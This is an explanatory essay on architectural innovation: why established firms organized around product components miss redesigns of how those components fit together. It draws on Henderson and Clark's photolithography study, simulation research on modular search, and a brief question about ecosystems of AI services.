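# Architectural innovation: why firms organized around components miss system-level redesigns, and whether AI services would too

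## Parts, architecture and the four kinds of innovation

An architectural innovation changes how the parts of a product work together but leaves the basic technology of each part the same. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) introduced the idea because the usual categories didn't explain why some established firms failed. Management researchers sorted innovations into incremental ones, which improve an existing design, and radical ones, which rest on different scientific or engineering principles. Incremental change mostly helps established firms, and radical change often hurts them. But some established firms did very badly against products that looked like minor variations on their own.

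Xerox is one of their two opening examples. It had pioneered the plain-paper copier, but in the mid-1970s competitors began to offer much smaller and more reliable copiers. These needed little new science or engineering, and Xerox had invented the core technologies itself. It still took the company almost eight years of false starts to bring out a competitive product, and in that time it lost half of its market share.

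The other example is RCA, the American electronics company. In the mid-1950s its research engineers built a prototype of a portable radio that used transistors. RCA was good at everything that went into it (transistors, radio circuits, speakers, tuning devices), but the company saw an inferior radio and little reason to pursue it. Sony, then small and fairly new, used the portable transistor radio to get into the American market. RCA followed, and had great difficulty matching Sony's models, although for many years Sony made its radios with technology licensed from RCA. (The basic transistor patent was a separate matter: according to EBSCO's *Sony Develops the Pocket-Sized Transistor Radio*, the Japanese company bought that licence from Western Electric in 1954, and RCA was a licensee too.)

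Antitrust action complicates the Xerox case. Until the early 1970s Xerox had almost no competition in plain-paper copiers, because it held more than 2,000 patents and refused to license them to rivals. The US Federal Trade Commission charged it with monopolization in 1972, and a 1975 settlement required it to license its copier patents to anyone who asked. Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, estimated that the settlement led other firms to file about 160 extra patent applications a year. Japanese firms accounted for nearly all of the increase, and their patents became more likely to contain words associated with smaller copiers. Between 1972 and 1977 Xerox's share of net new copier installations fell from close to 100% to less than 20%.

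So Xerox probably lost a good part of its share because it lost a legal barrier, and would have lost that part however well it understood small copiers. The settlement explains much less of the eight years, because Xerox had to share its patents but kept everything its engineers knew. The wider group even had a small machine before the settlement. Fuji Xerox (2020), the Japanese joint venture, dates its compact copier, the 2200, to 1973, two years earlier. According to FUJIFILM Business Innovation's *Product History*, exports of a Fuji Xerox model, the 2202, to Xerox's European affiliate began only in 1978. It is unclear whether either machine could have held off Canon or Ricoh.

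Xerox may also have been slow to respond because it didn't want the business. *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (Charles River Associates, 2026), a summary of the published version of Mamrak's study, describes the Japanese entrants as selling to low-volume customers whom Xerox barely served. A firm can knowingly neglect a market like that. The Xerox story alone can't show whether the company did so or failed to understand the new product, so it is best read as an illustration of the puzzle.

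### Components, interfaces and two kinds of knowledge

Henderson and Clark explain their terms with an electric room fan, whose main components are the blade, the motor, the blade guard, the control system and the housing. A component is a distinct part of the system that performs a defined function. Each component is based on a core design concept, which is the basic choice of how to perform that function. Using an electric motor to turn the blade, for example, is a core design concept. The particular motor in the fan is one physical version of that concept, and a manufacturer can replace it with a better motor without changing the concept.

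The architecture is the way the components connect and work together. Two fans can have the same list of parts and different architectures.

An interface is the agreed meeting point between two components, including what the designer of each may assume about the other. Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, gives the example of a cargo trailer whose box sits on a separate bed. The interface specification includes the dimensions of the contact surfaces, the positions and sizes of the bolt holes, and the greatest force the joint should have to bear. One engineer can then design the box and another the bed. Components can also interface without touching, as a television and its remote control do through infrared light. Henderson and Clark had physical parts in mind, but Ulrich notes that much of the reasoning applies to any distinct region of a product,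 such as a software subroutine.

Designing a product takes two kinds of knowledge. Component knowledge is knowing how a single part works and how to improve it, such as how to get more power out of a fan motor. Architectural knowledge is knowing how the parts affect one another and how to fit them together, such as how much air a given motor and blade will move, or how heavy the housing must be to suit the blade. A firm can have excellent component knowledge while its architectural knowledge is out of date, and most of the theory depends on that possibility.

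### The two-by-two table

Separating the two kinds of knowledge let Henderson and Clark classify an innovation by whether it keeps or overturns the components' core design concepts and whether it changes the links between components. The fan examples start with a manufacturer of large electric ceiling fans, with the motor hidden and insulated against noise.

| | Core design concepts reinforced | Core design concepts overturned |
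|---|---|---|
| **Links between components unchanged** | Incremental innovation: a better blade or a more powerful motor | Modular innovation: a digital dialing device replaces an analog one in a telephone |
| **Links between components changed** | Architectural innovation: a portable fan | Radical innovation: central air conditioning |

A ceiling-fan maker can design a better blade using what it already knows. Central air conditioning makes most of that knowledge useless, because it requires compressors, refrigerants and their controls, along with technical disciplines that a fan company has never needed. This problem is serious but easy to see, since everyone at the company can tell that nobody there knows about refrigerants.

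In the table's telephone example, a manufacturer replaces an analog dialing device with a digital one. The concept behind that part changes, so the manufacturer needs new component knowledge. To the extent that the rest of the telephone can stay the same, the manufacturer can keep using its architectural knowledge.

The portable fan reverses this. It has a blade, a motor and a control system, all of which the ceiling-fan maker is good at. But the motor now sits in the room next to the blade, and the fan is much smaller. The designers have to work out again how motor size and blade dimensions determine how much air the fan can circulate. Shrinking the fan probably also changes how the blade's performance relates to the weight of the housing. The company's knowledge of the components is still useful, but its knowledge of how they fit together may be wrong in places, and it can't find those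 places by studying the components alone.

Components can change somewhat in an architectural innovation. It often begins with a change in one part, perhaps just in its size, which then alters how that part interacts with the others. Henderson and Clark's test is whether the core concept behind each part, and the science and engineering that go with it, stay the same. They also say explicitly that their four categories are matters of degree, so an innovation can be more or less architectural.

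That is sensible, but if the categories have no sharp boundaries, researchers may be tempted to wait until an established firm has failed and then call whatever beat it architectural. To test the theory fairly, they have to classify the innovation by its engineering, without considering which firms succeeded.

Digital photography shows how much the classification can matter, because the term covers different kinds of innovation. *Innovation in the 21st Century* (Henderson, 2020) describes the first digital cameras as essentially conventional cameras with an electronic image sensor in place of film. Henderson calls the sensor a radical innovation, a complete departure from film, but in the 1990 table the swap looks modular because the camera's architecture stayed the same. Kodak, the dominant company in film photography, was an early pioneer of digital cameras and dominated that market for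 several years. Putting cameras into telephones, however, changed the architecture of the product and of the industry around it.

Henderson also writes that firms seem to find architectural innovation harder than either incremental or radical innovation. This is her overall impression, not a measurement, but she gives a reason. A firm can usually fit incremental work into its existing structure, and it can pursue a radical technology by buying another company or setting up a separate unit. But an architectural innovation needs the firm's existing skills arranged in a different pattern, so separating it from the rest of the firm doesn't work very well.

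### Modular innovations and modular products

In this literature, "modular" can describe either a kind of change or a kind of design. In the two-by-two table, a modular innovation introduces a new core concept inside a component without changing the links between components. A modular product is designed with stable interfaces so that engineers can change its parts separately.

Ulrich defines a modular product more strictly. Each function belongs to one component, and the interfaces are decoupled, meaning that a useful change to one component doesn't force a change to its neighbour. In his modular trailer, the box protects the cargo, the hitch connects the trailer to the vehicle, the springs suspend the trailer and the wheels carry the load to the road. An engineer can therefore soften the suspension by changing only the springs.

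His other trailer is integrated (he says "integral"). Its body has slotted upper and lower halves, and the strip of material between two slots acts as a leaf spring. The shell that keeps out the rain is therefore also part of the suspension, so any change to one has to take the other into account. An interface can also tie parts together. If the box grips the edge of the bed in a slot, a thicker bed for heavier loads requires a new box. Ulrich argues that no single architecture is best in all cases.

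A modular product can undergo any of the four kinds of innovation. In the modular trailer, a stronger spring of the same type would be an incremental innovation, and replacing the steel springs with an air suspension that fits the same mounting points would be a modular one. Going from the modular trailer to the slotted one would change which part does what, and would be largely architectural. Modularity makes the first two changes easier because the interfaces keep them from affecting the rest of the product. It doesn't make the third easier, because that requires changing the interfaces themselves.

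### Dominant designs, incumbents and entrants

Architectural knowledge stays current while an industry is still debating which architecture to use. Henderson and Clark give the example of the early automobile industry, where cars ran on gasoline, steam or electricity, had steering wheels or tillers, and had metal or wooden bodies. A firm in that position has to learn about different components and different ways of combining them, because it can't tell which combination will sell.

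Then the industry settles on a dominant design, a product architecture that it no longer reconsiders. For the car, this included a gasoline engine mounted on a frame instead of on the axles, and connected to the wheels through a transmission and drive train. Engineers then stopped asking with each new model whether to use gasoline. A dominant design often emerges because of economies of scale, or because a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

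Henderson and Clark argue that because firms now compete by improving components within a fixed arrangement, successful firms focus their limited attention there and stop studying other arrangements. This is reasonable, since a car company that kept a large steam department in case steam came back would have lost money to one that didn't. Meanwhile, the knowledge of how the parts fit together, which nobody has reason to question, becomes embedded in the firm's routines and structure.

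This mainly hurts incumbents, the firms already selling the previous generation of a product when a new one appears. An entrant, a firm new to that market, also has to learn the new architecture but has no old one to unlearn. An entrant can be an old company that knows the technology. Sony was small and fairly new when it took on RCA, but the firms that gained from Xerox's patents were already established. Mamrak found that the increase in Japanese patenting came from established firms with long experience in copier technology, while small firms and start-ups showed no benefit. Canon and Ricoh were entrants because of their position in the market.

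### The question about AI services

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded kind of task, such as translation, for users or for other systems. In an AI service ecosystem, separate developers build many such services, and people or programs combine them through interfaces. Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that services could in time cover nearly every task, including developing new services.

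Suppose a system designed and trained as a whole would do some important job much better than any combination of the available services. Each developer might be improving its own service quickly and measuring the improvement accurately. Would anyone notice that a different arrangement was better, and could they build it?

The fan company example doesn't settle this question, because Henderson and Clark confined their argument to manufactured products that a single organization designs and makes. An ecosystem has no single organization whose habits could make everyone miss the better arrangement at once, and an outsider can try a new combination without asking permission. But an ecosystem may also have nobody whose job is to look at the whole system.

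## Why working part by part hides a better arrangement

Once an industry has settled on a dominant design, its engineers rarely ask how the parts should fit together. They still use that knowledge every day, but as habits about whom to consult, what to read and where to look first when something goes wrong. Henderson and Clark's explanation of why incumbents fail is mostly about these habits.

### Where the architectural knowledge goes

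Henderson and Clark sort the habits into communication channels, information filters and problem-solving strategies.

A communication channel is a regular route by which people in a firm exchange information. Some channels are on the organization chart, while others are informal, such as an engineer always phoning a colleague who knows about a certain subject. A fan company with a settled product will probably have a motor group and a blade group. If the two share a supervisor and meet every week, it is because somebody once learned how strongly the motor and the blade affect each other. The meeting works even if everyone there has forgotten the reason for it. If the blade group never meets the housing group, people at the firm must have found over the years that they could design the two parts separately. Designing them separately might work for a ceiling fan but not for a portable one.

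An information filter is a habit of attending to some information and ignoring the rest. The engineers who design the fan's controller may find that they need to know a lot about the motor's torque and power but almost nothing about its materials, so they save time by no longer asking about materials. If a new design puts the controller right up against the motor, how well the motor's casing conducts heat might matter a great deal, but the controller designers would have no habit of checking it.

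A problem-solving strategy is a habit of first trying whatever worked last time. Engineers who have made several fans quieter may have learned that the quickest approach is to work on how the motor and housing interact. In a fan with a different layout, the noise could come from somewhere else, but they would still start with the motor and housing.

All of these habits save effort because nobody has to work out the product's interactions again for each new model. Henderson and Clark compare using them to riding a bicycle, which people do without conscious thought. Engineers are less likely to stop thinking about what they know of the components, because they keep working on them.

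### Not seeing the change, and not being able to build it

This causes two kinds of failure. A firm may not see that a rival's rearrangement matters (a recognition failure), or it may see that but be unable to build the new arrangement well (an implementation failure).

Firms have trouble recognizing a new architecture because the parts look familiar. Experts who know motors and blades well reasonably think they understand a new product made of them. Evidence that they are wrong has to come through the firm's old channels and filters, which may screen it out. In Henderson and Clark's fan company, the motor and blade designers keep talking to each other as before. They may be talking about the wrong things, and may find out only when the new fan runs into unexpected problems.

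Henderson and Clark's real-world example is the jet engine. Established aircraft makers understood that they would have to learn about jets. But they missed how a jet would change the interactions between the engine and the rest of the plane, so they treated it as the replacement of one part. Henderson and Clark count this mistake among the factors that led to Boeing's rise, but they spend only a paragraph on it and don't name the firms that made it or the interactions those firms overlooked. It also isn't a very clean case, because a jet works on a different principle from a piston engine, which makes the change at least partly radical by their own two-by-two table.

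After a firm recognizes an architectural innovation, it still has to learn the new architecture. Its engineers are used to refining a fixed design and now have to search among unfamiliar ones. Building new channels and filters from scratch is expensive and disruptive, so managers are tempted to adjust the old ones. But it is hard to tell which of them need to change. An entrant can organize itself around the new design from the start.

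Henderson and Clark give the example of a car hood. In the 1970s automakers began to use high-strength low-alloy steel, which allowed thinner and lighter body panels. One company's body engineers used their traditional methods to design a hood in the new steel, and in testing it resonated with the engine's vibrations. They then found that the traditional methods worked fine with traditional steel, "although no one knew quite why." The methods relied on some knowledge of how a hood behaves near a running engine, which the engineers had never had to state and which didn't hold for the new steel.

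These engineers were lucky that their hood shook during testing, so they knew something was wrong and investigated. A firm whose existing product works as well as ever gets no such warning that a better arrangement of the same parts is possible.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a firm failed to recognize an innovation or failed to implement its response. Henderson and Clark point out that an incumbent may invest heavily in a new technology while mistaking it for a small extension of what it already makes, so heavy spending doesn't prove that the firm has recognized the threat. In their study of chip-making equipment, they attribute the decline of one firm, Kasper, mainly to failures of recognition, and much of the decline of another, GCA, to problems of implementation.

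### What the argument assumes

Henderson and Clark assume that organizations are boundedly rational, meaning they have limited attention and can't consider every possibility. This assumption seems safe. Their argument also requires the architecture to stay the same long enough for people to stop thinking about it.

Two further premises are more doubtful. One is that a firm's knowledge and communication channels come to mirror the structure of its product. Henderson and Clark call this "clearly an approximation", and other researchers have since tried to measure how accurate it is. The other is that architectural knowledge becomes hard to change once it is embedded in routines and channels. Henderson and Clark call this an assumption too, and suggest that future research could find out how far firms can avoid the problem.

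The theory depends on firms being slow to reorganize their communication channels. If a firm could do it in a month, an incumbent that recognized an architectural innovation would lose only a month, and the theory would explain very little about market leadership. Henderson and Clark wrote when cross-functional teams, which bring people from different departments together on one project, were fashionable. They thought managers might be using these teams to keep knowledge of how components fit together from becoming embedded in those channels.

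### A worked example with two parts

Firms miss better arrangements when people overlook things, as described so far, but they can also miss them when their engineers overlook nothing in what they test.

Take a product with two parts, A and B. Each comes in an old version and a new one, and the performance of the whole product depends on the combination:

| | Old part B | New part B |
|---|---|---|
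| **Old part A** | 6 | 5 |
| **New part A** | 4 | 9 |

The firm sells a product with both old parts, which scores 6. Team A tries its new part in the current product, sees the score fall to 4 and goes back to the old part. Team B tries its own new part, gets 5 and goes back too. Both teams tested properly and got correct results, but the firm stays at 6 when a product with both new parts would score 9.

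Testing each part separately makes the best combination look like the worst. New part A lowers the score by two points and new part B lowers it by one, so an engineer who added the two results would expect a product with both new parts to score 3. That prediction is wrong because the effect of new part A depends on which part B it is paired with. It lowers the score by two points with old part B but raises it by four with new part B.

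A firm could find the better design by testing the two new parts together. Or one team could accept a worse product for a while, since one more change would then take it from 4 or 5 to 9. A firm that had never made the old product might also happen to start with one new part and one old one, which is one change away from the better design. It could still end up with the old-old design, because replacing the new part with the old version would also improve either mixed product.

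With two parts, testing every combination takes only four trials, so the firm in the example should run them all. But suppose a larger product has six parts with four options each. Testing the options part by part takes 6 × 4 = 24 trials, while testing every combination takes 4⁶ = 4,096. At one trial a day, the first takes less than a month and the second more than eleven years. If the parts don't affect each other, the 24 trials are enough to find the best product.

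The firm could also compromise by pairing the parts and testing every combination within each pair. That takes 3 × 4² = 48 trials, and it finds the best product as long as parts interact only within their pairs. But there are 15 ways to divide six parts into pairs. To choose the right one, the firm has to know which parts affect each other, and this architectural knowledge may be out of date.

### Firms that keep a change only if the whole product improves

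Researchers have studied larger versions of this problem in computer simulations, mostly using a type of model that Stuart Kauffman developed in biology. In these models, a design is a row of choices, each set to 0 or 1. Each choice's contribution to performance depends on its own setting and the settings of some of the others. Researchers call the set of all designs and their performance scores a landscape. A local peak, like the old-old product above, is a design that no permitted change can improve, although a better design exists.

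The simulated firms in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving* (Marengo and Dosi, 2005) follow the same rule as the two teams in the worked example. A division of labor sorts the product's parts into groups. The firm tries a change inside one group at a time and keeps it only if the whole product does at least as well as before.

Their smallest case has three parts and therefore eight possible designs, ranked from best to worst. The best is 100 (the first part set to 1, the others to 0) and the second best is 010. A firm that changes one part at a time can't improve on 010 once it gets there, because the three designs one change away rank third, fourth and sixth. From three of the eight starting points, it is certain to end up at 010. But if one team handles the first two parts together and another handles the third, the firm reaches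 the best design from every starting point. So the firm doesn't have to design all three parts together if it gives the right two to the same team.

The right groups are hard to find. Marengo and Dosi have a procedure for finding them, but it starts by ranking every possible design, which would already identify the best one. They conclude that working out the ideal division of labor is harder than solving the original problem. Real firms therefore have to guess which interactions matter most.

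They also argue that a market for parts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that, in the worked example, an outside supplier sells the new part A. Every customer has the old part B, so anyone who tries the new part A sees performance drop from 6 to 4 and returns it. Competition among suppliers of part A doesn't change this. The argument assumes that nobody tries both new parts at once, which is a strong assumption about a market, where any customer could in principle buy both. Whether a customer does depends on having a reason to suspect that the pair would work.

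Dividing the work too finely can still give a firm an early lead that lasts long enough to matter. Marengo and Dosi simulated firms working on a problem with twelve parts, each with two settings, which allowed 4,096 designs. Every part depended on the others, so no division into groups could guarantee the best result. One firm changed a single part at a time, while another could change any number together. The firm working part by part was well ahead for the first 180 steps shown, but then stopped improving permanently. The other kept improving slowly and reached the best design after more than 3,000 steps. Customers or investors choosing between the two early on would have picked the firm that never found the best design.

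Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2004), in *The Value and Costs of Modularity*, tested this with a larger problem, whose 40 parts interacted only within groups of five. Three populations of 100 simulated firms searched for better designs from the same starting point. The first changed one part at a time, the second worked within the correct groups of five, and the third worked within groups of ten. After 10,000 steps, every firm in the second population had found the best of about 1.1 trillion possible designs, and no firm in the other two had. The firms changing one part at a time were stuck on different local peaks, while those using groups of ten were still improving, but very slowly.

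In the early steps, however, the firms working part by part performed better. Brusoni and colleagues added competition by replacing the 20 worst performers every 50 steps with new firms that searched in the same way as the best ones. The firms working part by part then displaced those with the correct division of labor before the latter had time to pull ahead.

This explanation differs from Henderson and Clark's. The simulated firms have no filters or old habits, and they always learn the true score of any design they try. They miss the best design because they never try it, and competition can reward the kind of search that makes this likely.

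### A changing environment

Brusoni and colleagues found in simulations that when conditions changed quickly, firms that could change many parts at once gained more from search than firms that changed one. They moved all the firms to a new random position at every step and used a problem whose parts didn't interact, which should have suited part-by-part search perfectly. Many people expect the reverse because a firm with a modular product can replace the affected part and leave the rest alone.

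A sudden change often leaves a firm with a design that is worse than average. Redesigning everything at random will then probably bring it closer to average, which is a large improvement, while changing one part can only help a little. If a firm already has a good design, a random redesign will almost certainly make it worse. The result held when the shock affected only half of the parts and the firms knew which half. Marengo and Dosi had found something similar in their own model. The more often they reshuffled the scores, the larger the share of surviving firms that didn't divide the problem at all.

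I expect this advantage to shrink in practice, because in the simulation an attempt takes one step whether the firm changes one part or a thousand.

Redesigning a thousand real parts costs far more than redesigning one, and firms rarely choose their redesigns at random. In the version published in 2007, Brusoni and colleagues also summarize the result more carefully, describing modular search in volatile environments as inefficient "in the long run". They connect the result to system integrators, firms responsible for making separately designed parts work together, which often stay knowledgeable about parts that other companies make for them. The simulation contains no such firms, so this connection is an interpretation rather than a finding.

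### Teams that judge only their own part

In all of these runs, somebody checks the whole product's score before keeping a change. Real teams often can't, because the whole product doesn't exist yet. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) gives the example of Intel's Itanium processor. The project had up to 500 people, and separate groups each designed a piece of the chip without knowing exactly how the pieces would fit. When the project's leaders first put the pieces together in mid-1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. A new manufacturing process solved the size problem but delayed the project by a few months. When engineers then began to speed up slow signals, a change to one piece could force several hundred other people to rework theirs.

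Ethiraj and Levinthal simulate a product with 30 design choices, whose true structure is five modules of six choices each, with a few weak links between modules. The firm doesn't know this structure and may divide the product into anywhere from one to 30 modules. In each period, every team considers changing one of its choices and makes the change if its own module would perform better. Nobody checks the effect on the rest of the product. A product's score is the average contribution of its 30 choices, and a random design scores about 0.5.

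After 100 periods, firms that had guessed the correct five modules averaged 0.680. Firms that treated the whole product as one module averaged 0.663 but were still improving slightly, and they reached about 0.685 by the thousandth period. Firms with 30 modules fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Small mistakes in the number of modules did little harm, since results with three or six were statistically indistinguishable from results with five.

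Unlike the firm in the two-part example, which got stuck, the firms with 30 modules kept changing. Each team made changes that improved its own module but made another team's work less well, the other team responded, and the product as a whole didn't improve. A little of this can be useful. If team A in the two-part example had adopted its new part because it did well on the team's own tests, the product would have dropped to 4, and team B's new part would then have raised it to 9. But with 30 teams doing this at once, a firm can't keep a good combination when it finds one.

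Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who don't know the true structure should err towards too few modules rather than too many. This conclusion depends on how firms improve their products. When the simulated firms only copied whole modules from each other, having too many modules did less harm than having too few, because copying a small module replaces fewer choices at a time and so is less likely to replace a good one. When firms also made their own changes, having too many modules was again the worse mistake.

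Even then the difference per module was modest, with a loss of about 0.0059 points for each module too few and about 0.0075 for each module too many. But a firm in this setup can have at most four modules too few and as many as 25 too many, so much of the danger of having too many comes from how far a firm can overshoot.

Copying also requires knowing which components are good. Ethiraj and Levinthal note that copying works well for personal computers, where processors and disk drives have their own markets and buyers can compare them. The pieces of the Windows operating system have no separate market, so an outsider can't easily tell which ones are good.

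Fang and Kim (2018), in *The power and limits of modularity*, reran Ethiraj and Levinthal's model alongside the search rule that Brusoni and colleagues used, to find out why the two behaved differently. Much of the advantage of Brusoni and colleagues' rule came from letting a team change several choices at once. The result also depended on who evaluated the changes, and the two settings had to be combined. Fang and Kim advise managers who don't know whether their firm's modules match the real problem to try several changes inside one module at a time and have someone responsible for the whole organization evaluate them.

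### How much a simulation can show

These models are good at showing what follows from a set of rules. They show that firms can miss a much better product even when everyone reads the test results correctly, and that a method can outperform others at first but fall behind later. They also show that small changes in the rules affect the results, which would be hard to see in a verbal argument.

The simulations can't show how often real products are like this. The scores are random draws, and random landscapes contain traps because of how the researchers generate them. The models also leave out what engineers know. A fan designer can calculate that a larger blade will need a stronger motor, and will try the two together without first failing with each separately. The scores have no units either, so a gap between 0.680 and 0.663 can't be translated into market share. Above all, the models don't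 include an incumbent that looks at a rival's better product and fails to understand it, so that part of Henderson and Clark's theory needs evidence from actual firms.

### Models in which firms can change the architecture

The simulated firms so far can change their parts but not how the parts interact. Albert and Siggelkow (2022), in *Architectural Search and Innovation*, let their designers change both. Earlier research had found that changing many parts at once helps when they depend heavily on each other. Albert and Siggelkow found that changing only a few links between parts at a time worked better in the long run, however complex the product was. This takes many more successful steps, so designers who changed many links at once could be ahead in the short run.

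Small changes to the architecture tended to make the existing parts more valuable by connecting them better. Large changes often left the existing parts badly matched, and helped only after the designers had found a new combination of parts to suit the new architecture. A firm that copied a rival's new architecture but kept its own parts might therefore see little benefit.

Albert and Siggelkow use this to divide Henderson and Clark's category. In a pure architectural innovation, the parts need only minor adjustment. Their example is IBM's 1973 Winchester disk drive, which sealed the disks and reading heads in one dust-free housing so that the heads could sit much closer to the disks. In a composite architectural innovation, the parts also need substantial redesign. Albert and Siggelkow put Canon's defeat of Kasper in this group. The high-strength steel is an example of a third type, in which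 a new component comes first and makes new arrangements possible.

A firm may also be able to escape a local peak by temporarily making its product simpler and more modular. In the model in *Managing Complexity Through Selective Decoupling*, designers can suppress harmful interactions between parts. This tends to lower the best performance an individual part can reach, but it frees a stuck search and can raise the best performance of the product. Designers can later restore some of the interactions, and sometimes reach an integrated design they couldn't have reached by small steps from where they began.

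*Search and Performance in Ecosystems* (Zeijen, Marengo and Brusoni, 2023) extended the approach from single firms to an ecosystem, in which different companies make different parts and can buy from each other, combine several stages of production or redesign the architecture. Most of the gains from a redesign went to the few firms that introduced it, at the expense of the rest. Some redesigns only improved the product. Others also changed which firms depended on which, and these were mostly available to firms that made several parts or were close to the final customer. One example in the paper is General Electric, which used 3D printing to replace 855 parts of a turboprop engine with 12. Because General Electric designed the engine, it could make a decision that a supplier of one of those parts could not have made.

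## Photolithography, 1962 to 1986: four changes of leader

Henderson and Clark's evidence comes mainly from makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Between 1962 and 1986, the leading firms repeatedly lost their position to newcomers, some of whose machines looked much like the leaders' own.

### What an aligner does

A chip maker builds chips in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, it coats the wafer with resist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. It then shines light through a mask, a glass plate that carries the layer's pattern and blocks the light in some places. A solvent washes away part of the resist, and the rest serves as a stencil for adding material to the wafer or etching it away. The chip maker may repeat this up to twenty times, and each layer has to line up precisely with the ones below.

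The aligner positions the mask over the wafer, holds the two in place and shines the light. Its performance depends on the smallest feature it can print, its yield (the percentage of wafers that come out right) and its throughput (the number of wafers it can handle in a given time). *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) reports that the aligners of the late 1960s cost a few thousand dollars and printed features of 10 to 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). By 1994 a production aligner cost two to three million dollars and printed lines much thinner than a micron.

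Henderson and Clark argue that the core design concepts hardly changed between 1962 and 1986. Every generation of equipment had a light source, a way of transferring the mask's pattern to the wafer, an optical system for aligning the mask with the wafer, and a mechanical system for holding them. Some firms built machines that used X-rays or electron beams, which would have been a radical innovation, but chip makers hadn't widely adopted them for full-scale production. Each new generation changed which relationships between the parts mattered most.

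### From contact printing to steppers

The first commercial machines, contact aligners, pressed the mask against the wafer so that it cast a sharp shadow. This was simple and quick, but dirt trapped between the two could damage the mask, and the flaw would appear on every later wafer. In Invention & Technology's *The Near Impossibility Of Making A Microchip*, an engineer recalls chip makers buying masks by the truckload, using each one six to ten times, and throwing it away.

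A proximity aligner, which first appeared in 1973, holds the mask slightly above the wafer. Masks last longer, but the light spreads as it crosses the gap and blurs the shadow. The part that sets the gap therefore has to be accurate and stable. Its accuracy and stability depend as much on how it fits with the rest of the machine as on its own design.

The American instrument maker Perkin-Elmer went further and kept the mask well away from the wafer, using mirrors to project the image. It called its scanning projection aligner the Micralign, and Texas Instruments bought the first one in 1974 for $98,000. The mirrors gave a sharp image only in a curved strip about a millimetre wide, so the machine moved the mask and wafer through that strip together.

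The engineers' solution to the scanning problem is a good example of architectural knowledge, because changing a mirror let them use a cheaper bearing. In the original layout, the mask and wafer had to move in opposite directions at exactly the same speed. Two extra flat mirrors allowed both to ride on one carriage, but the image came out reversed, so a sideways bump would have moved the mask one way and its image the other. Dave Markle, an optical engineer, then replaced one of the flat mirrors with a pair joined at a right angle. This corrected the reversal, so sideways movement no longer mattered. The carriage didn't have to travel in a straight line, and the team could swing it on a simple hinge made of steel springs.

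Customers who switched from contact printing to the Micralign got far more usable chips. Invention & Technology cites a 1975 consulting report in which the share of usable calculator chips rose from 30% to 65% with the change.

The next generation of machines exposed one small part of the wafer at a time, moving the wafer between exposures. The American company GCA began selling such a machine, called a stepper, in 1978. Its glass lens projected the pattern onto the wafer at a tenth of its original size. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Reduction Projection Exposure System (Stepper)*, this stepper was slower than the best projection aligners and printed details about as fine, but it produced far fewer defects. A one-micron speck of dust on the mask shrank to a tenth of a micron on the wafer, too small to print. Chip History's *GCA* instead says the stepper printed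 about five times finer detail than projection aligners, but that customers were really won over by how accurately it lined up successive layers.

In a stepper, the size of the area the lens covers and the strength of the light together have a large effect on throughput, because a smaller area means more exposures and a weaker light means longer ones. The moving stage under the wafer has to work closely with the alignment system. The lens also determines how much error the rest of the machine can tolerate. Henderson gives the two formulas that engineers used:

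smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ NA

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ NA²

NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of the size of the lens, and k depends partly on the resist and was about 1 in the late 1970s. Depth of focus is how far the wafer can be from its ideal height before the image blurs. With light of 0.436 microns, a typical wavelength at the time, a scanner with an NA of 0.167 could print features of about 2.6 microns with a depth of focus of 7.8 microns. GCA's first stepper had a lens with an NA of 0.28, which reduces the feature size to 1.6 microns and the depth of focus to 2.8 microns. The features are 40% smaller, but the depth of focus is little more than a third as large. A firm can't get the full benefit of such a lens unless it also positions the wafer more accurately.

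Second-generation steppers had larger lenses that reduced the pattern by a factor of only five, and they aligned the mask separately at each exposure site. Nikon introduced a five-to-one machine in 1981. It exposed 15-millimetre squares instead of 10-millimetre ones and had almost three times the throughput of the earlier type, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *g-line stepper*. GCA's five-to-one stepper came out in 1983 and Canon's in 1984. Throughput in these machines depended on calibration and stability, and engineers had to control distortion through the relationship between the lens and the mechanical system.

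Of the four changes, the move to projection is the weakest example of architectural innovation. A contact aligner only casts a shadow and has no part that forms an image, so Perkin-Elmer's mirrors did a job that no component had done before. Proximity aligners and second-generation steppers are better examples because they did the same jobs as their predecessors with the same kinds of parts.

### The field study

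Henderson and Clark collected the research and development costs and the sales of every product the industry's firms worked on from 1962, when the first commercial project began, to 1986. Henderson later used such data for statistical tests, published in 1993. The two researchers also compiled a technical and managerial history of each project. They contacted at least one member of each development team and interviewed more than a hundred people between March 1987 and May 1988, most for about two hours. Where they could, they spoke to the senior design engineer of each project and a senior marketing executive at each firm, and checked what they heard against company records.

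They then wrote a short history of each firm, sent it to the people they had interviewed and to others who knew the firm well, and discussed its accuracy by telephone. Experts corrected their technical history of the industry in the same way.

This was unusually careful for a study of its kind, and it probably caught many errors about dates and machines, but it did less to correct for hindsight. People describing in 1987 what their firm had thought in 1973 already knew which machines had won, and so did the people checking the accounts. Hindsight is less likely to have distorted the cost and sales figures than the explanations of why firms acted as they did.

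Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it was unlike the car and ceramics industries, where Clark had first developed the idea. Aligner firms were much smaller and their technology changed faster. The researchers also chose it because it offered several examples of architectural innovation hurting established firms, so it is useful for studying how such failures happen but not for estimating how common they are.

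The table gives each firm's percentage of all sales in each generation, after adjustment for inflation:

| | Contact | Proximity | Scanners | First steppers | Second steppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cobilt** | 44 | | under 1 | | |
| **Kasper** | 17 | 8 | | 7 | |
| **Canon** | | 67 | 21 | 9 | |
| **Perkin-Elmer** | | | 78 | 10 | under 1 |
| **GCA** | | | | 55 | 12 |
| **Nikon** | | | | | 70 |

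No firm led two generations. Perkin-Elmer fell from 78% of scanner sales to 10% of first-generation stepper sales, and GCA fell from 55% of first-generation stepper sales to 12% of second-generation sales. Henderson and Clark warn that these shares are distorted because firms were still selling all of these products. The distortion is greatest for second-generation steppers, which were early in their commercial life in 1986, so Nikon's 70% share covers only early sales.

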